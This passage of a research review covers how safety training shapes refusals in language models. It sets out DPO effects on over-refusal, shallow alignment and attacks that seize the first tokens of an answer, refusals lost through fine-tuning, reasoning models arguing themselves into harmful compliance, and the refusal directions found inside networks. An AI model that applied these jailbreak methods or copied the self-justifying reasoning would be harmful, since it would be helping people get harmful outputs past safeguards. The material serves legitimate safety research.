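The evidence on DPO is mixed. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on safety data in Hausa, a West African language. SFT raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 9.6% to 40.5% with 3,000 examples and to 24.5% with 10,000. DPO after either SFT run lowered the share to 11.0%, and the model still refused all 500 harmful prompts.

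The untuned model also refused all 500, apparently because it could barely write Hausa, so this result doesn't show that DPO worked. After DPO on the smaller dataset, the model's helpfulness and the quality of its refusals were almost the same as the untuned model's. DPO may have undone most of what SFT had taught instead of teaching a finer distinction. There was little reason to expect one from the preference pairs, because their prompts came from a dataset organised by categories of harm, so the pairs didn't directly reward helpful answers to ordinary requests.

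The DPO loss shows why the choice of pairs should matter. Suppose a model becomes more likely to refuse everything, so that the log-probability of any refusal rises by 5 and that of any other answer falls by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on a pair changes as follows.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Harmful answer | 0.69 | 0.31 |
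| Harmless | Helpful answer | Another helpful answer | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | Refusal | 0.69 | 1.31 |

If all the prompts are harmful, refusing everything lowers the loss as much as refusing selectively. If half the preference pairs instead have harmless prompts with two helpful answers, refusing everything still lowers the average loss, to 0.50. If the rejected answers to those harmless prompts are refusals, refusing everything raises the average loss to 0.81, so training discourages it.

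Zbib and colleagues tried both kinds of harmless pair. After SFT, they ran DPO on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. Each cell again gives the percentages of harmless and harmful prompts refused.

| Model | After SFT | DPO with two helpful answers | DPO with a refusal as the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
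| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

The choice of pairs made surprisingly little difference. With either design, false refusals fell in both Qwen models and rose in Llama. The harmless prompts came from a general collection, so discouraging refusals on them may have had little effect on the more sensitive prompts in the test. Ordinary Alpaca data had the same weakness in the trigger experiment.

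DPO results can also vary greatly between runs. In another run with two helpful answers per harmless pair, Llama refused 75% of harmless prompts, although nominally only the order of the data file differed.

Two other studies found heavy over-refusal after DPO. One of them, *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested STAIR-DPO, a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It resisted jailbreaks much better than the original model but answered only 64.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, against the original's 93.6%. Preference pairs that mostly favour refusals could cause this drop, but STAIR also trains the model to reason about safety, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO.

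*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports a false refusal rate of 69% for a Qwen2.5 1.5B model after DPO safety training. Further fine-tuning on harmless data reduced it to 32%. In the same study, 5,406 filtered preference pairs gave better results in Llama 3.1 8B than the larger original set.

A reward can penalise unnecessary refusals directly. Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with one reward for safe responses and another for answering harmless prompts, including prompts written to look like jailbreaks. Their model answered 99.2% of harmless XSTest prompts and also resisted jailbreaks better than STAIR-DPO on average. The reward may not fully explain these results, because the model also drafts a summary of its answer and checks that summary for safety before replying. Its training data also included some examples of safe completions, which offer supportive help instead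 of a flat refusal.

DPO can weaken refusals if its preference pairs come from ordinary conversations. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that DPO on such pairs lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The drop was only 6.8 points when the last part of pretraining had included safety data, so the effect of DPO on refusals depends partly on what the model learned before post-training. These results might help explain why Tülu 3's safety scores fell after DPO, since most of its preference data were also unrelated to safety.

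## Training experiments on jailbreak vulnerability

DPO on ordinary conversations can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even though nothing in the preference pairs rewards compliance with them. This may be because safety training makes only a small change to the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which it calls shallow safety alignment.

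### The first few words of an answer

The chance that a model complies with a harmful request is the chance that its answer starts by complying, multiplied by the chance that it continues complying after such a start. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.9 in a base model, which gives 0.72. If safety training lowers the first to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.009 and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But an attack that makes the answer start by complying will still succeed 90% of the time.

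To find out whether real models follow this pattern, Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer that another model had written. At each position $k$ in the answer, they calculated how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

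$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, $x$ is the request, and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. As a simplified example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 as the first token while the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is then 2.16. If the chat model gives a later token a probability of 0.60 and the base model gives it 0.55, the divergence there is only 0.005.

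In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once the answer contained a few harmful words, the chat model predicted the next token much as its base model would. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the safety data.

In a second test, the base models were given the opening words of a refusal as the start of their answer and continued from there. The table shows how often the finished answer was harmful.

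| Start of the answer | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the first five words of a refusal, the base models were about as safe as the chat versions, which gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Base models evidently learn from pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training only has to teach them to begin one. The Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. In Kim and Kim's experiment, stock openings like these made models refuse more harmless requests.

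### Why later words change so little

Qi and colleagues suggest that neither main training method gives a model practice in recovering once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write SFT examples don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings to penalise.

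Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason, based on the loss itself. In SFT, the push on the target token's raw score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.98 for the first word of a refusal if its probability is 0.02, but only 0.05 for a later word with probability 0.95, which the base model can already predict from the start of the sentence. They prove for both SFT and DPO that if the base model is nearly certain of every token after some point, training mostly affects the tokens before that point.

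Real text doesn't meet that condition. Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the next token in two Llama base models rose sharply after the first few positions. However, they treat values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. The measurements therefore support only the weaker claim that later tokens get a smaller push than early ones, which may not be enough to explain why the later tokens change so little.

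*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a more general explanation. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so weights that affect early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. If this were the main cause, SFT would be shallow on any subject, whereas on Lyu and colleagues' account it should be shallow only where the base model can already continue the text. Comparing refusals with training answers that a base model predicts poorly throughout would help decide between the two explanations.

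### Training that reaches later words

If shallow training causes jailbreaks, deeper training should prevent some of them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, they trained it to give an ordinary refusal, and half the time to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers to preserve its usual behaviour. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. Two figures in a cell come from two sets of requests.

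| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Control of the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% / 65.6% | 18.4% / 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% / 84.3% | 11.3% / 1.0% |

The improvement extends to attacks that the training didn't imitate, which supports the idea that the different attacks share a cause. On ordinary requests, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test doesn't show whether the model refused more harmless requests that sound alarming.

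This training also included more refusals, which might have helped on their own. Lyu and colleagues ran the missing control with the same safety data and starting model. After further SFT on ordinary refusals alone, attacks that control the start of the answer still succeeded 75–84% of the time, depending on how many tokens they controlled. Recovery examples lowered this to 4–21%. The position of the refusal in the training answers therefore matters more than the number of refusals.

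Lyu and colleagues' main finding is that depth is not enough, because even a long refusal could turn into a harmful answer if harmful text appeared partway through it. After the model was trained to recover from bad starts, attacks that inserted such text still succeeded 18–34% of the time. When they trained the model to recover at many different points in an answer, the rate fell to 3–6%, while attacks on the start succeeded about as often as after the earlier method (7–21%). The model seems to have learned to recover mainly from the interruptions it was trained on, much as mismatched generalisation would predict.

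On a separate benchmark, the new training also reduced the success rate of jailbreaks that use optimised prompt text from 34.5% to 2.5%. But the baseline was the original chat model, so extra refusals could explain some of the drop.

Another approach moves the decision to refuse away from the first word. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a conversation, commit to a decision and only then reply. The models with and without safety training diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterwards. According to the paper, this removes the single point of attack that shallow training creates. However, overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the change, so one short stretch of the output still strongly influenced the reply. The training also made the reply harder to corrupt after a wrong decision, which ordinary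 shallow training doesn't do.

### Loss of refusals after harmless training

Shallow training could also explain why refusals are easy to lose. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks, then measured the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. They repeated each run with a loss that protects the first five tokens.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary SFT | Llama 2, protected | Gemma 1.1, ordinary SFT | Gemma 1.1, protected |
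|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The protected loss multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient at token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(-\beta_t\, s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the rise in that token's log-probability since fine-tuning began. The constant $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely. If it is the third token, the weight has fallen to 0.02 and learning there has almost stopped. If it is the thirtieth, the weight is still 0.89.

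A training loss that limited changes to the model's probabilities for the first few response tokens prevented most of the damage, so fine-tuning probably removed Llama 2's refusals by changing those tokens. The same loss reduced the attack success rate after deliberately harmful fine-tuning from 88.9% to 4.6%. It had little effect on how well Llama 2 learned to write summaries and database queries, but the model's maths accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

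Gemma lost very few refusals with ordinary SFT, even though its answers to harmful requests had begun with the same few words just as consistently as Llama 2's. Shallow training therefore doesn't by itself determine how fragile refusals are.

DPO and reinforcement learning on mostly harmless data can have a similar effect. Tülu 3's safety scores fell after DPO, but its published averages don't show why. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the same institute trained with the Tülu 3 recipe.

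| Checkpoint | Jailbreak prompts not refused | Plain harmful requests not refused | Harmless but sensitive prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25% | 15% | 56% |
| DPO | 39% | 23% | 69% |
| Final, after reinforcement learning | 43% | 23% | 70% |

After DPO, the model refused fewer requests of all kinds. This reduced over-refusal but also weakened jailbreak resistance, so a single safety score would hide both changes. The measured compliance rates are too high because the automatic judge labels many refusals as compliance, and part of the rise after DPO could reflect a change in how the model words its refusals. The further four-point increase after reinforcement learning is small enough to be noise.

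### Training on mathematics and code

Reasoning models can also lose refusals when their chain of thought supplies a reason to comply. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models trained to reason at length about mathematics, science or code. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this, and then complied. Others reasoned that the question was hypothetical or that the answer might do some good.

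The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and came from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Phi-4. On 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak attempt, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and 60–95% of the time after. The chain of thought contained arguments for complying in 20–60% of the harmful answers, so such arguments explain only part of the increase.

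These rates may be somewhat too high. A judge rated answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5, and the threshold for a successful attack was only 2. The researchers also fixed the chain of thought at 500 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often use. But the starting models had low rates on the same test, so the low threshold alone can't explain the difference.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases in which a model reasoned its way into complying, it had also described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the same requests, the models labeled 95–99% of them unsafe. This behavior doesn't seem to be copied from training examples. One model, s1.1, acquired it from training on 1,000 reasoning examples, in which Yong and Bach found none of the phrases common in such reasoning, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

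A small amount of safety data was enough to restore refusals. Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 from its starting model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety, about 5% of the total. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. Bianchi and colleagues found that a similar share, 2–5%, was enough in ordinary instruction data. Yong and Bach's retrained model still argued for compliance in the chain of thought before about 37% of its safe answers, but it no longer acted on those arguments. The 95% figure covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how the added data affected over-refusal.

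### Whether reinforcement learning preserves refusals

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to RLVR. It reports that Qwen2.5 models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code were at least as safe as before on five sets of harmful prompts.

They also give a theoretical reason. With a penalty on distance from the starting model, the ideal result of RLVR is to reweight each possible response $r$ by $w(r) = \exp(g(r)/\beta)$, where $g(r)$ is the chance that the response earns the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $s(r)$ is the chance that the response is safe, the share of safe responses changes by

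$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with both terms calculated under the starting model. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and nothing changes.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt are safe and $\beta$ is 0.1. If safe and unsafe responses are rewarded equally often, half will still be safe after training. If unsafe responses are rewarded 60% of the time and safe ones 40%, the safe share falls to 12%. The theory also assumes that training has reached its optimum on the prompt in question. RLVR on mathematics never scores answers to harmful requests, so its effect on refusals depends on how training on some prompts changes responses to others, which the theory does not model.

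The experiments have limits too. Three of the six RLVR models started from base models, which had few trained refusals to lose. The two SFT models learned from long written reasoning, while the RLVR models that Cho and colleagues trained themselves learned from short school maths problems, so a difference between them could come from the data as well as the training method.

Two other studies found losses, so RLVR can weaken refusals. In Yong and Bach's study, the models that argued themselves into complying with harmful requests included some whose reasoning training used only reinforcement learning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* reports that a small model came to refuse less during RLVR on a narrow task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, even though training penalized distance from the SFT model. Cho and colleagues' models may have avoided this because of their starting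 points or because training stopped early, but no one has yet varied these factors one at a time.

### What pretraining contributes

How much refusal a model loses also depends on its pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* describes six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that differed only in the next 500 million tokens of text, about 1% of their pretraining. All six then went through the same SFT, which included safety data, and the same DPO on general preferences. After SFT, their refusal rates on harmful requests were within about one percentage point of each other.

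DPO lowered the copies' refusal rates by different amounts, which a safety test after SFT would not have detected. Some losses were much larger than the nine-point average already mentioned. On three sets of harmful prompts, the copy whose pretraining ended with web text lost an average of 32.2 points of refusal, while the copy whose pretraining ended with discussions of harmful requests lost 24.0. The web-text copy's loss ranged from 11.7 to 51.9 points across the three sets. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection. Safety text also helped only if it came last, so it may protect refusals less in a model that is then trained on trillions of other tokens.

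*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing all harmful text from pretraining prevents jailbreaks, using small models in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Stating what a drug does counted as harmless, even if the effect was bad, but naming a drug in answer to a request for a way to cause a bad effect counted as harmful. The researchers removed every harmful statement from pretraining and then taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The model refused direct requests, but attacks on the start of the answer succeeded 30.6% of the time, and harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers to 43.2%. The model could still produce harmful answers because it had learned what each drug does and could work backwards from an effect to a drug.

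Removing all mention of bad effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues got better results by keeping those facts and inserting short labels throughout the pretraining text that marked the preceding passage as safe or unsafe. The rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, with accuracy at 75.0%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of labelled web text was also more resistant to all four types of attack tested than a model with ordinary pretraining. However, its SFT answers contained the same labels, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

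### Repeated runs of the same training

Each of these experiments compares a few models, and two models can differ by chance even if their training data are identical. Chang and colleagues measured the size of these chance differences. They took 25 pretraining datasets, which they call data recipes, and for each one used three base models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their random seed. They put each base model through the SFT and DPO stages of the Tülu 3 recipe twice, with the training examples in a different order each time, which gave 150 models in total.

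Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. A prompt's score is the share of answers that were not refusals. The researchers then correlated the scores of each pair of models. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a score, so even identical models would look different. To correct for this, the researchers divided each correlation by a measure of how consistent a model's own scores are. For one pair, a raw correlation of 0.933 became 0.985.

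| What two models share | Correlation of scores | Correlation for particular combinations | Chance that a reliable jailbreak carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 0.421 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 59% |

A reliable jailbreak here is a prompt that works at least nine times in ten. The three rows were in the same order for all 25 recipes. Repeating pretraining on the same data had a much larger effect on which prompts worked than reordering the post-training examples did. Pretraining on different data had only a slightly larger effect than repeating it on the same data.

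The lower correlations still look high because some requests are easier to refuse than others and some attacks are stronger, whatever the model. For 1,212 of the prompts, each of which combines one of 300 requests with one of 91 attack templates, the researchers could subtract both effects. The third column shows the remaining agreement on particular combinations, where models from different runs had much less in common.

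When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, small differences in the order of the processors' calculations were enough to produce different models. Models from these runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to 0.984. The pattern also held for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, but nobody has repeated the experiment with large models.

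Testing a single checkpoint gives limited evidence about an attack or a data recipe. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of model pairs that differed in post-training order, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining run. A researcher who compared two data recipes using one model from each would misjudge which recipe was less vulnerable in 23% of comparisons.

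The data recipe, base model and post-training seed contribute in different proportions to how often a model fails than to which prompts it fails on. The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in average failure rates, the base model within a recipe for 32% and the seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for the data recipe is 12% to 70%, and with a different judge, the base model accounts for 49%, the seed for 28% and the recipe for 23%.

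The post-training seed changes only the order of the examples, so the 19% doesn't measure the contribution of post-training as a whole. Because every model had the same SFT and DPO data, losses and settings, the study can't measure how much a better recipe would help.

### Replacing the safety data

In one further experiment, Chang and colleagues changed the recipe by replacing the 110,800 safety examples in Tülu 3's SFT data with the same number from other public sources, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts equal. They left the other SFT examples and the DPO stage unchanged, and used the three base models from their main data recipe.

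The same pattern held among models trained on the new safety data. Two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.966, and two from different runs at 0.788. But when one model was trained on the old safety data and the other on the new, the correlation was only 0.558, even if both came from the same pretraining run. Changing the safety data therefore had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than repeating pretraining did. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they limit their claim about pretraining runs to cases where post-training is fixed.

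Almost all of the change came from the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, on which models from the same run correlated at 0.390 across the two sets of safety data. On the 1,212 prompts built from templates, they correlated at 0.821, higher than the 0.773 for different runs with the old data. Only the old safety data included training prompts from WildJailbreak, so safety examples seem to have their largest effect on the kinds of attack they resemble.

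The new data also appeared to make the models safer, again contrary to the researchers' prediction. The judge counted 49% of answers as non-refusals with the old data and 25% with the new. Much of that gap may come from the judge, which mistook refusals for compliance more often in the main set of models. Correcting for the error rates in two human-labelled samples gives roughly 26% and 22%. The 26% figure is less certain because only ten of the labelled answers behind it came from models trained on the old data, and those ten alone would put it nearer 37%. The real improvement could therefore be anywhere from a few percentage points to about fifteen.

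## What changes inside the network

Training experiments can show that changing the data alters a model's behavior, but not how the model produces that behavior. Some researchers therefore look inside the network for the computations behind an abstention, a confident error or a refusal. Their work can help show whether post-training creates a new mechanism or makes new use of one the base model already had. This requires comparing the base model with the post-trained model, but many studies examine only the post-trained one.

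### Reading activations and testing the reading

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer updates the list by adding to the numbers in it. OLMo 2 1B has 16 layers and keeps 2,048 numbers per token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and look for directions in that space that correspond to something recognisable.

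The simplest method compares average activations. Suppose each token had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) on prompts the model refused and (1, 1) on prompts it answered. The difference, (2, 0), is a direction, and a prompt with a high first number lies further towards refusal. Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that predict something from the activations, such as whether the model will refuse. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few "features" at a time, chosen from many thousands. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

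All of these readings are correlations. A probe may pick up the topic or wording of a prompt, and the model may make no use of what the probe detects. To find out, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes. One method, called steering, adds a multiple of a direction:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A large push in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful tests include random directions for comparison. Weakening a direction that is already active often gives better evidence than a strong push, because it tests whether the model was relying on that direction.

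### Familiar names and the default "can't answer" response

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to the real film title "12 Angry Men" and another to the made-up title "20 Angry Men".

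The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, so they existed before post-training. The researchers then changed them in the chat model while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain on almost every question. Preventing the network from writing to that feature's direction made it abstain much less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstention slightly, and in one case made the model invent an answer about a basketball player who doesn't exist.

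The pushes were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so the test that blocked the direction is more convincing. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the tests are causal and support the researchers' conclusion that chat training made new use of an existing mechanism. They can't show whether SFT or a later stage did this, because the study used no checkpoints between the base and chat models.

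The same features affect recall. To answer a question about a person, the model uses attention to fetch facts from the tokens of the person's name, and it attends less to unfamiliar names. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature on a familiar name, the model attended less to that name too.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network, used it to map which features influenced an answer, and tested the map by changing features in the original model. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their examples are chosen from those successes.

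In one example, Haiku was asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know. It apologised and said that it had no definite record of him. Features that respond to the chat format itself had switched on a group of "can't answer" features, which produced this response. So the model abstains by default in a chat. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed this default, and the model answered "Basketball".

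When Haiku was asked about Batkin, strengthening the known-answer features made it name a seemingly random sport, and weakening them when it was asked about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the features for unknown names didn't stop the model from answering about Jordan, and most interventions had to be strong to have any effect. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they found only part of the mechanism.

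Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The researchers attribute the default to fine-tuning and describe the model in this example as operating as a base model, but its weights had still been through post-training. The example shows that the default depends on the chat format, but it doesn't show what Haiku's actual base model would have done.

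This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the answer is unknown. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model abstained. It also abstained without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

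If false familiarity is a common cause of hallucination, errors should be frequent for subjects that a model encountered in training but learned little about. Results from Huang and colleagues fit this loosely. In their tests, confident errors peaked for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. However, the prompts gave the models little room to abstain.

### Where confidence in a wrong answer forms

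Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the network a model becomes confident. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. For answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, they found the layer from which the answer's first token stayed the top prediction. The table gives that layer's average depth as a share of the whole network.

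| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 98.2% | 98.2% |

In Mistral 7B, the top token had almost no lead over the second for the first 85% of the layers. Within the next three layers, its lead grew to more than 4 logits, making it about 55 times as probable as the second. The pattern was much the same for right and wrong answers.

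The base models showed this late rise too, so post-training didn't create it. After post-training, many more wrong answers reached high confidence this way. Right and wrong answers look similar partly because the researchers selected both groups for high final confidence. The base models also made few confident errors, which left only 97 to study in Mistral and 50 in Qwen3.

The paper's appendix weakens its conclusion that confident errors give no early warning inside the network. Probes on two of Mistral's earlier layers, halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 75–81% of the time. Ferrando and colleagues got a similar 73% from a single feature in an earlier Gemma chat model, read just before the answer began. Some sign of a likely error therefore exists before the model outputs a token. This sign may reflect how obscure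 the subject is more than whether the answer is true, and these probes can't separate the two.

Post-training seems to affect earlier layers as well as the last ones. Halfway through the network, the instruction-tuned models already spread their predictions over fewer tokens than the base models did.

These layer readings are correlational. A decoding method that offsets the final prediction with an earlier layer's prediction comes closer to a causal test. It removed only 8.3% of the confident errors in Llama 3 8B while keeping 97% of the confident right answers, so the late layers don't usually seem to overwrite a correct answer formed earlier. For obscure subjects, the first token of the right answer typically ranked 42nd in Mistral's final predictions and 16th in Qwen's, compared with 6th and 5th for the better-known subjects in TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues describe the right answer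 as suppressed, but a model that had never learned the fact would also rank it low.

### The refusal direction across training stages

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses harmful requests.

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) looked for this refusal direction in the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and intervening on the direction barely changed its behaviour. The SFT checkpoint refused nearly all the prompts, and the same intervention had a clear effect. The effect was much larger after DPO and stayed larger in the later checkpoints. The direction changed little after SFT, so the later stages seem to have made refusal depend more heavily on the existing direction.

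Labunets warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any training stage. The test could also miss a direction related to refusal in the base model, because that model hardly ever refuses and there is almost no refusal behavior for the test to change.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a refusal direction from the Llama 3.1 8B base model to the activations of an SFT version made that version refuse 85% of inputs. The same direction had a smaller effect on the base model itself. The base model may therefore already represent something close to refusal, which SFT connects more strongly to the output. However, the paper treats the 85% figure as an abnormal case. The base model's direction also worked less well in the fully instruction-tuned version, and the paper suggests that DPO may have reduced the tendency to refuse. That would agree with the fall in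 refusals after DPO that Chang and colleagues measured in OLMo 2 1B.

Lindsey and colleagues propose a similar split between pretraining and fine-tuning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in software, that were active mostly on ordinary pretraining text. These fed into more general "harmful request" features, which were active mostly in chats. Autoencoders trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. The researchers hypothesise that a model learns about separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to trigger a refusal. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that base models can already continue a refusal once it has begun. However, the evidence comes from connections inside one finished model. A direct test would follow those connections through training.

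The training objective may also affect the refusal direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, one trained with ordinary SFT, one with a variant called Ra-SFT, and one with ORPO, a preference method. All three objectives moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the Ra-SFT direction. These results describe only geometry, so two models with different directions could still refuse the same prompts.

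### Representations of over-refusal

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that false refusals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct don't simply use the same direction as correct ones, so developers can't treat over-refusal as only a matter of setting the right threshold. They gave the model harmless tasks that involved alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about making chlorine gas. They then compared its activations on the tasks it wrongly refused with those on tasks it answered and on harmful requests it refused.

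The average direction for over-refusal only partly matched the direction for harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.41. The over-refusal direction also varied by task. For example, wrongly refused translation requests had activations close to those of translation requests that the model answered, and far from those of refused harmful requests.

A causal test supports the distinction. Intervening on the harmful-request direction reduced correct refusals more than false ones. Task-specific interventions eliminated the false refusals while affecting correct refusals less.

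This fits the idea that over-refusal comes from harmless phrases that a model has learned to associate with refusal, since different tasks would contain different phrases. But most of the harmless prompts placed alarming text inside a task, while the harmful ones were mostly direct instructions, so refusals of harmful prompts may look more uniform partly because the prompts were more uniform. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of refusal as early as the first layer, which Maskey and colleagues acknowledge may reflect surface wording. They studied only the finished model, so their results don't show when the separate directions appeared.

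### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

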